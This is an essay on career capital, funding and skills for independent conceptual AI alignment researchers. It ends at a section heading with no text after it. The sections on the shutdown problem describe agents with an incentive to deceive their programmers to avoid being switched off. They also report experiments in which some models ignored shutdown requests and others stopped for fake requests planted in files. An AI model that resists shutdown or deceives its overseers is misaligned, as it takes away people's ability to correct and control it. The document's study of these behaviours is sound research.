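# Career capital and exit paths for researchers in conceptual AI alignment theory

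## What is conceptual alignment theory, and what would career capital mean for someone who does it?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend. Conceptual alignment theory is the part of the field that studies what goals, agency and safe behaviour are in advanced AI, using argument and mathematics with little or no experiment. Researchers in one branch, agent foundations, try to describe idealised agents mathematically. Some conceptual theorists have salaried jobs, and others are independent researchers, who have no employer and usually live on personal grants.

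After a few years, an independent theorist may have no research degree, published papers or engineering job to put on a CV, only forum posts about problems most employers have never heard of. They may need an exit path, meaning a route from full-time theory into another role, inside or outside AI safety. How hard that move is depends partly on what their theoretical work involves.

### The shutdown problem

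*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) states mathematically the problem of building a capable AI system that lets people switch it off. Three of its four authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit long associated with agent foundations. The four worried that almost any goal gives a system a reason to stay on. For example, a machine whose goal is to bring someone coffee can't do so if it is switched off (the example comes from *Shutdown problem*, an entry on the forum LessWrong).

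The agent in their model has a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, and it picks whichever action gives the highest score on average. It acts once. The programmers then press a shutdown button or leave it alone, the agent sees which, and it acts again. Soares and colleagues wanted a utility function that meets five requirements:

1. It rewards shutting down if the programmers press the button.
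2. It gives the agent no reason to stop them from pressing it.
3. It gives the agent no reason to press the button itself, or to get someone else to.
4. It gives the agent a reason to build other agents only if those agents obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent pursues its ordinary goal.

The obvious design gives the agent its ordinary score if nobody presses the button, and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent has an incentive to prevent a press if the fixed reward is too low, and to cause one if it is too high. Suppose the ordinary goal is worth 10 points and there is an even chance of a press. The agent can deceive the programmers, which cuts the chance of a press to one in ten but lowers the value of the ordinary goal to 9. If the reward for shutting down is zero, the agent averages 5 points by behaving normally and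 8.1 by deceiving them, so it deceives them. If the reward is 100, the agent does better by provoking a press. Raising the chance to nine in ten, with the same 1-point loss to the ordinary goal, earns it 90.9 points on average, against 55 for behaving normally. Neither trick helps the agent if the reward is between 7.75 and 10.25. That range narrows as the tricks take less away from the ordinary goal, and if they take nothing away, only a reward of exactly 10 removes the incentive to use them.

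So the natural fix is to set the reward for shutting down equal to the value the agent expects from continuing to run, which makes it indifferent to the shutdown button. The agent then has no motive to interfere with the button, but it also has no motive to repair the button if it breaks, which Soares and colleagues wanted a well-behaved system to do. Penalizing the agent for deception does not help much either, in their view, because it gives the agent a reason to look for ways of influencing the programmers that fall outside the definition of deception. They ended with no proposal that met all their requirements. In February, Nayebi (2026) still described the existing proposals as only partly meeting the five requirements.

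Later theorists asked whether the problem had a more basic cause than the choice of reward. Wentworth (2023), in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, traced it to maximising itself, because the behaviour people want around the button implies an agent with incomplete preferences, meaning that it neither ranks some pairs of options nor treats them as equal. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a general result in 2024, which Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), that it plans by reasoning backwards from its later choices, and that it cares about tampering with the button only for its effects. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed whenever it prefers what it expects to get without a press.

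Thorstad does not dispute the proof but objects that too little follows from it. One example is Thorstad's dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. An agent that prefers to carry on may likewise lose that preference when asked to stop. An argument for existential risk also depends on agents resisting shutdown when their own actions are about to cause a catastrophe, which requires further assumptions about their goals. Disputes in this field are often like this one, with people disagreeing about whether the assumptions describe any machine that will be built rather than about the mathematics.

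### The same question put to existing models

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, instead measured how often existing models failed to stop when told to. They cut off recordings of AI agents working on programming tasks, inserted a shutdown request and logged what the model did next. The model could check a signature to see whether the request came from an authorised operator. Seven models, 150 tasks or recorded sessions, six wordings and ten cut-off points gave 63,000 tests.

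Across all models, non-compliance was 0.8% on one coding benchmark, 3.6% on another and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any single model, 11.7% on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2. In a smaller set of runs without the signature check, Qwen's rate on the same benchmark was 47.5%, and the rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from zero to 23%. Without the check, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which seldom ignored a genuine request, also stopped for 26 of 32 fake ones that the researchers had planted in files and query results.

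Researchers cannot tell from these numbers whether any utility function meets the five requirements, and they could not have predicted the 11.7% from a proof that one does. But the same people can do both theory and experiments, and Thornley is a co-author of the experimental paper. Its first author, Param Biyani, lists an affiliation with MATS (formerly short for ML Alignment Theory Scholars), a selective fellowship that pairs early-career AI safety researchers with mentors.

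For a career, the important difference is how easily an outsider can judge the result. A record is legible if an outsider can assess it without reading the work closely, as with a degree or a conference paper. A hiring manager with no interest in theories of agency can see what Biyani and colleagues built, how many tests they ran and the code they released. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "conceptual" more narrowly, for alignment research that neither experiments nor formal methods can easily check. By that standard, the proofs about the button are easy to assess, but judging whether the button is a good model of anything is hard and takes a reader who knows the field.

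Many theorists have no experiments to show, and they say this is deliberate. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes days of reading maths books, pacing around and trying to formulate and prove theorems, and compares the question "what experiments do you plan?" to being asked for a soldered prototype. Altair argues that powerful agents do not exist yet and that current models do not show the phenomenon in question. A commenter who identified as an outsider to AI safety replied that humans and current models can both be tested, and asked why the field should give money or status to a theory that explains neither. Another commenter pointed to Turing machines and Einstein's thought experiments as ideas that began with thinking. They were arguing about science, not jobs, but a theorist who applies for experimental work should probably expect some version of the outsider's question.

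### An independent researcher's job in 2021

John Wentworth's 2021 post *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* makes independent research look inviting. Wentworth was 29, expected to make about $90,000 that year, had never been to graduate school and chose every research question personally. A grant application took about a day to write, and an answer came in about a month. Wentworth posted most of the results directly to LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum. These are one person's figures from a time when, according to the post, the main grantmaker complained of having too few good projects to fund. That grantmaker, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), made small grants to individuals from 2017 until the announcement of its closure in 2026.

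Wentworth says that independence means self-employment "and everything that goes with it". Independent researchers have to set their own agenda. Because the field has no shared framework, a large part of the job is writing to explain why they chose a problem and the tools for it, and what success would look like. Wentworth says this writing is necessary both for getting paid and for getting useful replies. Wentworth left a data science job in late 2018, tried several things over the following year and received a first grant in late 2019.

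The post's section on legibility is about being legible to grantmakers. Wentworth passes on a rough model from one of the LTFF's managers, in which an applicant usually needed an application that showed a real grasp of the alignment problem (which was rare), a reference from someone the managers trusted, or visible online writing that showed the same grasp, with LessWrong posts as the central example. Wentworth thought newcomers would mostly have to rely on the writing. People other than funders could still find a forum record very hard to judge.

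The post is a recruiting pitch by someone for whom the path had worked, and it has no figures on people who left a job and never got a grant. *My research agenda in agent foundations* (Altair, 2023) gives a more cautious timetable. After a year of independent work without advisors or teammates, Altair compared the stage to the start of a PhD and reported having learned a great deal but produced no notable results. Altair hoped to have something that could make a paper by the end of the third year and a substantial body of results by the end of the sixth. A doctoral student on that schedule would have a supervisor to write references and might finish with a degree.

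### Career capital

Career capital is whatever improves a person's later job options. *Career capital*, a chapter in a 2026 guide from the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, divides it into skills, connections, credentials, character and runway (how long a person can live on the money they have). To fit theorists better, this list can drop character, which hardly shows on a CV, and split credentials in two, since the guide's "credentials" include both a law degree and a good blog, which are very different assets for a theorist. The resulting categories are skills, credentials, a visible record, contacts and references, and savings.

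Only some of this career capital is valuable to employers outside AI safety. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Career capital* calls it "flexible" when it is useful across a wide variety of jobs, and notes that 80,000 Hours used to recommend building this kind to people unsure of their direction but has since put less weight on it. The distinction still matters a lot for someone on short grants.

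Savings are the most flexible form of career capital. *Which jobs put you in the best long-term position?*, from an earlier edition of the 80,000 Hours guide, puts the savings needed for a major career change at 12 to 18 months of living costs. Degrees, especially quantitative ones, are also useful in many fields. According to 80,000 Hours' *Which jobs best advance your career?*, quantitative degrees open jobs in technology, policy and the private sector. The same chapter notes that recruiters know what a job at McKinsey implies but find a job at "Random.io" harder to evaluate. Recruiters outside AI safety would probably also find two years on LTFF grants hard to evaluate.

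Most of the career capital that a person gains from a few years of independent theory is specialised. Probability theory is useful in many jobs if the applicant can prove to an employer that they know it, but a detailed memory of why each proposal for the shutdown button failed is useful in very few. Forum posts count mainly with people who read the forum, while a published paper or working code is recognised more widely. By Wentworth's account, a reference from a respected alignment researcher could be enough to win an LTFF grant. It would mean little to a bank, which would prefer one from a former manager.

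### Three starting positions

How much that matters depends on the person's earlier education and work. Wentworth wrote that causes such as alignment had drawn mostly on undergraduates, in part because they would "work for peanuts". 80,000 Hours puts the fastest growth in people's working skills at roughly ages 25 to 35, so a theorist who starts straight from college, with a bachelor's degree and no work history, spends some of those years without a manager or a team. If a grant then goes unrenewed, the person has some forum posts, perhaps a few contacts in one small field, and an ageing degree, which may be the only one of these that an outside employer can evaluate.

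A former software engineer or scientist takes less of a risk. They give up pay and may let their technical skills go stale, but they keep job titles that recruiters understand, former managers who will take their calls and, quite possibly, savings. Wentworth was in this position himself, and the post recommends the path especially to postgraduates and adjunct professors who already have technical skills. A 22-year-old who quit everything after reading it was taking up the same work without the same fallback.

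The safest of the three, at least from month to month, is a salaried theory post at a nonprofit, which also provides colleagues and an employer's name for the CV. Such posts are scarce. In a 2023 career review, 80,000 Hours found fewer roles in theoretical safety work than in experimental work, and named the Alignment Research Center as the main nonprofit with theory jobs for people who were not leading research. It also listed a couple of company teams and guessed that most theory jobs were in universities. A salaried post doesn't make career capital more transferable, because the employer's name means a good deal inside AI safety but not much outside it. The job also lasts only as long as one organisation has money for theory and remains interested in it.

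## How secure is the funding for conceptual alignment work?

Independent theorists usually know from the start when their funding will end. The LTFF made more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026, worth just under $35 million, or a little under $43,000 each on average. That average includes grants to organisations as well as individuals. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported in *April 2023* that in the sixteen months from January 2022 the fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants, or about $37,000 each, including $316,000 for the fellowship now called MATS.

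Individual theorists often got less than the average. These are some of the grants from the fund's list for the same period:

| Work | Length | Grant | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations, extending a MATS project | 3 months | $24,000 | $8,000 |
| Formal alignment and agent foundations | 6 months | $30,000 | $5,000 |
| Turning ideas such as goals and wanting into computational concepts | 6 months | $24,000 | $4,000 |
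| Geometric rationality and its use in decision theory | 6 months | $11,000 | $1,833 |
| A research agenda on corrigibility | 18 months | $30,000 | $1,667 |
| Study and research in agent foundations, and starting a group in Buenos Aires | 6 months | $6,000 | $1,000 |

Some of these people may have had other income, and $1,000 buys more in Buenos Aires than in Berkeley. Only the funding in the top row matches the $90,000 a year that John Wentworth expected to make in 2021, and it lasted three months.

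### Applying and waiting

The LTFF accepted applications at any time. By 2023, a single fund manager usually investigated each one, and the chair reviewed the decision. The median wait for an answer was 29 days. Asya Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), written when she stepped down as chair, reports a mean of 54 days and a small number of very long delays.

Bergal blamed the way the fund was set up. Its managers had other jobs and gave it perhaps three to ten hours a week, with nobody really managing them, while the number of grants rose from 34 in 2020 to 263 in the year to March 2023. One applicant wrote on a forum that they had applied at the end of April, emailed twice over four months and heard nothing. The fund apologised and said it had missed the emails. An applicant with no salary or current grant has to find four months' rent during a delay like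 that.

The acceptance rate at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) also nearly halved, from 37.4% in the period up to April 2023 to 19.3% over the next eleven months (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024, *May 2023 to March 2024*). Applications had risen from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. The LTFF raised its bar for grants at the end of 2022, after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose charitable arm had been a large funder in the field. Bergal and colleagues calculated that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year. In mid-2023 they also put on hold the weakest 40% or so of the applications that cleared the higher bar.

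A theorist could therefore have sent the same proposal to the same people a year apart and received different answers. A rejection from 2023 is weak evidence about the quality of the work, but it leaves the same gap in a CV as any other rejection.

Funders also find theory hard to judge. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, recommended $100,000 over two years for the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, whose research agenda tries to base alignment on learning theory. In the write-up that Bergal and colleagues published, Habryka admits that he had engaged fairly little with the agenda and had found nobody who could explain it simply. He relied on positive references and on Kosoy's contributions to other people's online discussions. This helped Kosoy, who was well regarded by people the managers trusted.

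Applicants the fund's managers didn't know probably had a harder time. A former fund manager commented under Bergal's post that managers relied heavily on personal networks because they had so little time, and that people they already knew were much more likely to get money. The fund later published a fictionalised list of nine applications it had narrowly accepted or rejected. None of the nine projects was in agent foundations. Several of the applicants had papers in major machine learning venues, so an unknown theorist without papers was competing for the last of the money against people with stronger publication records.

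### Six months at $5,000 a month

If the $30,000 grant in the table runs from 1 January to 30 June, it provides $5,000 a month. From this, the researcher pays for health insurance and the employer's share of payroll tax, and also has to handle administration, all of which an employer would normally cover. Habryka thought self-employed people should get 20% to 40% more than employees to make up for this. By that rule, the stipend is worth about $3,600 to $4,200 a month as a salary. The pay was modest to begin with, since the fund's rule of thumb was to offer new grantees roughly 70% of what they could earn in industry.

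Not everyone accepts that self-employment costs this much. One American researcher found that being employed through an institute would require a bigger grant than receiving the money directly, for the same take-home pay. The grant would also have to cover the employer's payroll taxes and the institute's cut, and self-employed people can claim a tax deduction that employees can't. But this compares two ways of receiving a grant, so it doesn't show that $5,000 from a funder is worth as much as a $5,000 salary.

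Suppose the researcher spends $3,500 a month, including the tax that an employee would also pay. At the middle of Habryka's range, that leaves about $350 a month to save, or $2,100 by the end of June, which is enough to live on for 18 days. 80,000 Hours suggests saving 12 months of living costs for a major career change, which would take ten years of unbroken grants at that rate.

The researcher also has very little time to produce anything before applying for a renewal. To get an answer by 30 June at the LTFF's median speed, they have to apply by 1 June. A cautious researcher who plans around the 54-day mean would apply by 7 May, after four months of work. If they used January for background reading and April for writing up, the application is based on what they found in February and March.

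Two months is short for any research, but especially for theory. Altair's timetable allowed three years to produce something that could become a paper. A researcher on six-month grants would need five renewals to cover that period. Even with an 80% chance of getting each renewal, the chance of getting all five is only about one in three.

### Renewal

In a forum discussion of an earlier grant round, a reader asked the LTFF's managers what grantees did when the money ran out, worried that they would go back to universities and established organisations because one grant wasn't enough to live on. A fund manager replied that many grants to individuals paid for retraining or one-off projects, so most would not be renewals. The manager said the fund would renew a grant if the person had made strong progress and working independently was still their best option.

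The manager added that the bar for renewals tended to be higher because the LTFF practised hits-based giving, which means funding many projects and expecting most to fail and a few successes to make up for the rest. Such a fund can take a chance on someone once and then decline to renew the grant, which leaves much of the risk with the grantee.

The same manager thought it was hard to do great work alone, and wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit the applicant. On this view, a grant is best used as "bridge" funding for someone who falls just short of what employers want, so that they can build a better portfolio and apply again. Other managers worried more about bad incentives in established institutions, especially universities, and were more willing to fund independent research.

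A commenter objected that there were too few jobs to move on to, and that competition for entry-level posts in AI safety was so fierce that failing to get one was weak evidence about a person's ability. The manager largely agreed, and had seen extremely talented people fail to get PhD places that they would surely have won a few years before. But the manager still preferred to help organisations grow faster, because independent work seemed much worse than a job at one, especially for anyone who might want a traditional career later. The commenter replied that the founders of the existing safety organisations had managed without AI safety mentors, and was trying to build communities in which independent researchers could support each other. Habryka shared the reader's original worry and said the fund had not found a great solution.

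Grants seem to have led to jobs most reliably for people doing experiments. According to Zhang and colleagues, the LTFF paid Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for two years, and Smith's team published well-regarded work on finding interpretable features inside language models. Linchuan Zhang, a fund manager, believed that Anthropic had later hired some of the independent researchers the fund supported in this area. Researchers in agent foundations had far fewer potential employers.

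Theorists did get renewals, though. Kosoy's grant followed one of similar size in late 2020. The LTFF gave Alexander Turner, who worked on a mathematical account of why AI systems might seek power, about $30,000 in each of 2020, 2021 and 2022, and then approved $220,000 for a full year. Habryka disagreed with Turner's choice of directions throughout but thought the work was good. Turner's case is only partly an example of living on theory grants, because the 2022 money topped up a university fellowship and the 2023 plans included experiments on trained models.

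The LTFF paid one researcher for a two-month trial of independent alignment work. The researcher spent a week or two on an open problem in each of several subfields, loved the freedom, and after the first month applied to Lightspeed Grants for funding to continue, but was turned down. With no income until another grant came through, the researcher signed up with a local food delivery service to pay the rent and planned to enter a machine learning competition with prize money. The researcher writes cheerfully about all this and still recommends that others try a trial of their own, but advises them to have a flexible source of income ready.

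Such rejections were common. Richard Möhn, another independent researcher, also had grant applications fail. One Lightspeed round drew about 600 requests totaling around $150 million. Its evaluator found $15 million to $20 million of grants that would have met the usual bar but expected to have only $5 million to $10 million to give, so some good applicants were bound to get nothing.

### Losing a salaried post

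A salary solves most of these problems while it lasts. In June 2024, MIRI parted with its agent foundations team because MIRI's leaders no longer expected such work to succeed in time. That judgement depended as much on how soon dangerous AI might arrive as on anyone's research, so the team's members probably couldn't have saved their jobs by proving better theorems.

At the time of *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Abram Demski had been out of work for a little over a month and had not found funding. Demski had begun losing research time well before the salary stopped, and much of it in the first half of the year had gone to the discussions that led to the team's closure and then to grant and job applications. Demski had mostly stopped worrying about money, "for my own sanity & happiness", and had gone back to agent foundations. Several people inside and outside MIRI had recommended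 this over switching to something else.

Demski also set up a Patreon page for monthly donations. Demski wrote that it would be much nicer to get money from many people who valued the work than to keep justifying it in grant applications. The top tier was $50 at first, and a commenter warned that a salary would take hundreds of supporters at that level. Even the $5,000 a month in the example above would take 100 such supporters, before fees. Someone soon joined a new $500 tier, but Demski did not expect Patreon to become the main source of income.

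Few theorists would have been better placed than Demski to look for funding. Demski had worked at MIRI, the best-known institution in the subfield, and commenters described how much they had learned from the research. But some of MIRI's work was highly secret, which left Demski feeling burned out and, in Demski's view, slowed the research by cutting it off from feedback. Demski planned to publish more on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum and perhaps write academic papers. A theorist who does secret work for a salary may have less to show the next employer than one who had to publish to win grants.

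Two funders are safer than one, but perhaps not by much if both are in the same small field. Kosoy's 2023 grant from the LTFF covered half of a stipend, and MIRI paid the other half. MIRI gave up its agent foundations team in 2024, and the LTFF announced its closure in 2026.

### After the LTFF

The LTFF closed because its managers wanted to spend their time on other projects and many more funders had entered AI safety since 2017, not because it lacked money, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026). The announcement also describes legal trouble with some of the grants that the fund's departing lead had been most excited about, including grants to individuals rather than organisations. These grants took up disproportionate time and created disproportionate risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund. The lead had begun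 to choose which grants to consider based on what the charity could easily handle.

That should worry lone theorists more than the closure itself, because individuals are harder to fund than organisations, however good their research is. The charity is working on ways to make grants to individuals easier. Of the remaining money, about $2.8 million was for existing applicants and similar projects, much of it through a new platform called Lightcone Commons, and about $0.9 million was to seed a successor at the same charity, the Transformative AI Fund.

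The Transformative AI Fund accepts applications from individuals at any time and, unlike the LTFF, has a full-time head. If it answers quickly and reliably, as it hopes to, it will fix the problem that Bergal described, though its staff have warned that the first few months will be slower. But its launch announcement is mostly about starting organisations. The fund argues that the field has plenty of fellowships, courses and training grants for individuals, but too few organisations that can hire people and put large sums to use. Most of its grants will be under $150,000, and it is particularly interested in writing founders their first cheques.

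A theorist who wants six months to think is eligible, but three theorists who propose a small institute are closer to what the fund most wants. One of the three would then have to raise money, hire people and keep accounts, and so would do less theory.

Lightcone Commons is a funding system from the nonprofit that runs LessWrong. Evaluators rank the projects they would fund, and donors decide which evaluators to follow and how far to follow them. Donors who want to fund the same project share the cost in proportion to how much they are giving overall. The organisers expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million.

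Under this system, an applicant needs only one enthusiastic evaluator with enough money to give, rather than a committee's approval, which helps unusual projects. But evaluators don't have to read every application. The blogger thezvi (2026), one of the evaluators, plans by default to skip anything outside their core interests, according to *Introducing Lightcone Commons*. That plan follows a round at a related fund with more than 200 applications even after filtering, too many for anyone to keep track of. A theorist therefore needs at least one evaluator who cares about theory.

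Applying to Lightcone Commons is easy. Its *Apply for funding* asks what applicants are working on, what they would do with the money, who is involved and some logistical details. Individuals in almost any country qualify, though payments to Russia and India are nearly impossible. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* says evaluators can recommend people who never applied, and puts the average wait for a charitable grant at more than six months.

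The platform should beat that, but its timetable is awkward for someone on a six-month grant. Rounds come every three months, applications close two months before the decisions, and the money can take another month to arrive. The first round closed in late August 2026 and its grants are now decided, with the next decisions due around 22 January 2027. If the rounds keep to this schedule, a researcher whose current grant runs from January to June 2027 could apply by 22 February and get an answer in April, but would have less than eight weeks of work to show. Waiting until 22 May would allow almost five months of work, but the answer would come in late July and the money perhaps in late August, nearly two months after the old grant ran out.

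Applicants can, however, keep editing an application after they submit it, so they can revise the February version later. Some donors also give individuals a budget to make grants at their own discretion. The organisers hope that in later rounds most successful applicants will get at least part of their money from these individuals within a week or two.

### If money becomes plentiful

Many people in the field expect a great deal of new money. Nan Ransohoff has estimated that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give away in the US. Anthropic has gone public, so some of its staff can now sell shares, and a number of them want to fund AI safety. If even a small part of this money reaches individual researchers, a proposal that was rejected in 2023 might well be funded in 2027.

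New donors' money would not benefit all kinds of work equally. thezvi predicts that these donors, who are busy and expert in other things, will by default put a lot of their money into "legible, safe choices" and miss small or strange opportunities. Funding a lone theorist is both small and strange by most donors' standards. Lightcone Commons is partly an attempt to prevent this, and its success will depend on which evaluators the donors trust.

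Some of the larger sums for alignment already go through institutions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its partners have £27 million for alignment research, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and 60 applications (fewer than 8%) won grants. A theorist without a university can sometimes apply for academic money through a virtual institute, which administers the grant for a fee. But winning a grant may still be difficult without a PhD or publications.

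Researchers on short grants also need a funding boom to last until their renewals. Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, has a sense that the field may be back in a period of freewheeling grantmaking much like 2022. Anyone who left a job for a six-month grant in July 2022 would have been applying for a renewal just as FTX collapsed and the LTFF raised its bar for funding.

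Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person Chen consulted relayed a 10% estimate from Anthropic's model Claude, and would have guessed higher if anything. Chen suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the field's biggest donors, have a lot of their wealth tied up in AI, as do the companies' own employees. Tallinn and Moskovitz were both listed as donors for the first round of Lightcone Commons.

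Another of Chen's respondents suggested that a crash might not matter so much, because safety funding would be worth much less in a world where AI had stalled. That may be true for the field, but a researcher with 18 days of savings would still need an income, and the technology companies that might otherwise hire them would probably be cutting staff at the same time.

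## Which skills does conceptual work build, and which does it leave unbuilt?

The most detailed public account of what conceptual alignment work teaches comes from a small team at MIRI, which Vivek Hebbar led from September 2022 to September 2023. Nate Soares, first author of the corrigibility paper, mentored the team. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) is a written conversation on LessWrong in which Kwa, a team member, looks back on the year. Three teammates and Soares added their own accounts. All of them were judging their own work or their colleagues', and six people with one mentor can't show what theory work teaches everyone. But they went through much of the same year and came away with different views of it, which helps separate the effects of the work from those of the arrangements around it.

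### A year on Hebbar's team

Hebbar, Kwa and Peter Barnett started in September 2022. James Lucassen and Thomas Larsen joined from MATS around January, and Jeremy Gillen joined in May. They had little experience. Barnett had a master's degree, though in physics. Nobody else had more than a year and a half of research experience, and many had only done MATS.

The team began with the "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI system's capabilities may carry over to new situations better than its alignment does. Barnett recalled that they first asked how existing alignment proposals would break if this happened, perhaps with a long paper to follow. They then tried to understand how Soares saw the problem, which led them to the more basic question of how an idealised agent that chooses its actions for their results would think. For most of the year, by Kwa's account, they would take up a problem,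 find that it was intractable or wasn't what they really wanted, and drop it after a few days to a few months.

In about one week out of six, the team talked to Soares for around four hours a day, or roughly 170 hours over the year. A participant in *Related discussion from Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* put the total at more than 200. A doctoral student who sees a supervisor for an hour a week gets about 50 hours a year. But if the team took a wrong turn just after one of these weeks, more than a month could pass before Soares saw it, and Barnett thought they had often lost several months to work that Soares didn't consider promising. Kwa would have preferred a short meeting every week, but Soares had said this would be more of a burden.

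By March, Kwa had decided that the project wasn't producing enough concrete problems, and cut back to a quarter of full time. Kwa had also asked Soares which other research would be acceptable, and they came up with two ideas. One was to get an interpretable system to solve Winograd schemas, which are sentences where it takes common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. The other was to understand how neural networks transfer style. After several months of occasional work and little progress, Kwa asked Soares for advice and learned that neither idea excited Soares much.

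Kwa was "pretty underwhelmed" by the team's output but did learn to think more concretely about cognition, the main skill Soares had wanted to teach. Kwa felt the team "learned very little" from the abandoned directions, and concluded that general research experience is real and that this kind of theory needs far more of it than the team had.

### How the others saw it

Gillen disagreed with much of this. Gillen had learned more in the previous six months than at any other time, and found the mentoring on research methods extremely valuable, although the project had failed to solve any part of alignment. Gillen found Kwa's complaint about the lack of concrete problems odd, because much of what they were trying to learn was how to turn a vague confusion into a concrete problem.

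One of Gillen's examples began with a search for the simplest agent that could learn more about the world without its goal changing meaning. Gillen built the agent around a Bayes net, a diagram of variables and how they depend on each other, so that it could replace one part of its world model with a more detailed version and leave the goal mostly alone. Barnett pointed out that this agent couldn't plan to gather evidence. To fix that, they had to let the agent model its own future planning, which led them to problems that earlier theorists had worked on. Gillen learned why that earlier work existed, but found nothing that was new to other people.

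Kwa replied that anyone trying to learn a skill should pick problems they can solve at least half the time, and the team was solving far fewer than that. Hebbar, who was more comfortable with open-ended problems, was still working on a direction begun in late June and said it wouldn't have existed without Soares's mentoring. Barnett's view fell between Kwa's and Gillen's.

The dates explain part of the disagreement. Barnett noticed a sharp improvement around June 2023, when the team finally understood what Soares wanted from them and began to learn specific research methods. Kwa had gone part-time three months earlier, after working full-time through the worst months of the project. Gillen had only just arrived, and so saw mostly the best of it.

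Soares had only skimmed the conversation but thought it lacked context. Hebbar had asked him to mentor a group of friends, and Soares was happy to give them money but reluctant to give much personal attention. They settled on occasional attention and gave it what Soares called a "sad/grudging shot". Soares also remembered Kwa asking how to learn these abstract skills by studying the inside of a small language model, and not seeing any way to do it. The side projects were meant partly as practice in following one's own curiosity.

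Soares and Hebbar's team also had trouble talking to each other. Kwa wrote that Soares became visibly distressed when the team seemed to misunderstand something, and that this taught them to disagree less. In the *Related discussion*, Soares said that an earlier conversation with another researcher had caused frustration, while the ones with Hebbar's team had caused despair. A junior researcher who stops voicing objections doesn't find out which of those objections were wrong.

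Other readers defended early theoretical work. Kwa had argued that biochemistry advanced through data. In Kwa's example, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out that hereditary information must be digital, but researchers needed X-ray images of crystals to find the structure of DNA. A commenter who had studied neuroscience replied that researchers in that field still understood very little after a century of increasingly fine measurements, because they needed a theory to know which facts to collect. The commenter added that the physicist Erwin Schrödinger had reasoned in 1944 that the hereditary molecule must be stable but not repetitive, and that this had guided the search for DNA. Kwa partly agreed, and added a note to the conversation saying that the comment had changed Kwa's mind about how easily more data would have led to relativity.

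If the commenter is right, somebody has to do this slow early work, but inexperienced people may not learn much by doing it, which was part of Kwa's complaint.

### Why scarce feedback slows learning

In *My research process*, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, uses "research taste" to mean the intuitions and judgement behind all the open-ended decisions in a project, including the choice of important and tractable questions. Nanda compares developing it to training a neural network, which needs many examples of what worked and what didn't. A researcher may learn within hours or days whether an experiment was a good one, but learning whether a whole project was a good idea can take months, so they see few examples of that kind a year.

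Small differences in judgement matter a lot because they compound. *A model of research skill*, which draws on interviews with Nanda and other researchers, gives the example of a theorem that takes four steps to prove. Someone who picks the right move 80% of the time at each step succeeds in 41% of attempts. Someone who picks it 60% of the time succeeds in 13%.

Kwa's seven months of full-time work included about five weeks with Soares. If the team learned one thing about choosing directions in each of those weeks, it learned about five lessons. A researcher who tests one small hypothesis a week gets about thirty results in seven months, though most of them will be about details. The theorists' lessons were also harder to interpret. A direction can fail because the problem is too hard for anyone, because it has little to do with alignment, or because the researcher missed a step that a better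 mathematician would have seen. Kwa never learned how Soares came up with the pairs of conflicting intuitions that the team was supposed to start from, and found other members' attempts "dumb or inscrutable".

Nanda's advice comes from supervising more than 20 papers. He wrote *How I think about my research process* for people studying the inside of neural networks, and hopes it suits other experimental fields with short feedback loops. Applying his advice to theory is an extrapolation, but Kwa's account fits it well.

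### What a failed project leaves behind

If the researchers who tested whether AI agents obey shutdown requests had found that every model stopped when told to, their paper would have been less interesting. But they would still have had the code, the logs and 63,000 recorded tests, and could have run the same tests on the next model. They would also have become faster at building such tests.

A theorist who drops a wrong definition usually has to drop most of the work that depended on it, and other people may not be able to build on what remains. Hebbar noted that work on a problem nobody has formalised depends on having a particular intuition, so one person can have enough of that intuition to make progress and still be unable to pass it on. An employer is even less likely to see what the person learned.

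This isn't true of every failed theory or every failed experiment. Kwa's side projects don't seem to have left much behind. But in *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, the theorist Mark Xu describes failed proposals that were valuable. He and his colleagues were working on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. They thought there was a real chance that one of their early proposals would work. None did, but the failures gave them a much better idea of where the difficulty lay, and they published the proposals along with the counterexamples that ruled them out.

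Hebbar's team published very little, partly because Soares worried that some of the ideas could help companies build more capable AI. According to Kwa, members needed approval to share Soares's ideas outside the group. They could share their own ideas, but first they had to work out which of them derived from Soares's, and the conversations this required discouraged them from sharing anything. (Soares later commented that the agreement had left such decisions to Hebbar's judgement, and that the rest of the team may not have known this.) The secrecy also limited the criticism they received. Late in the project they talked to Buck Shlegeris, who had previously worked at MIRI, and he pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left sooner if Shlegeris had raised them earlier.

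### The skills people gained and the ones they missed

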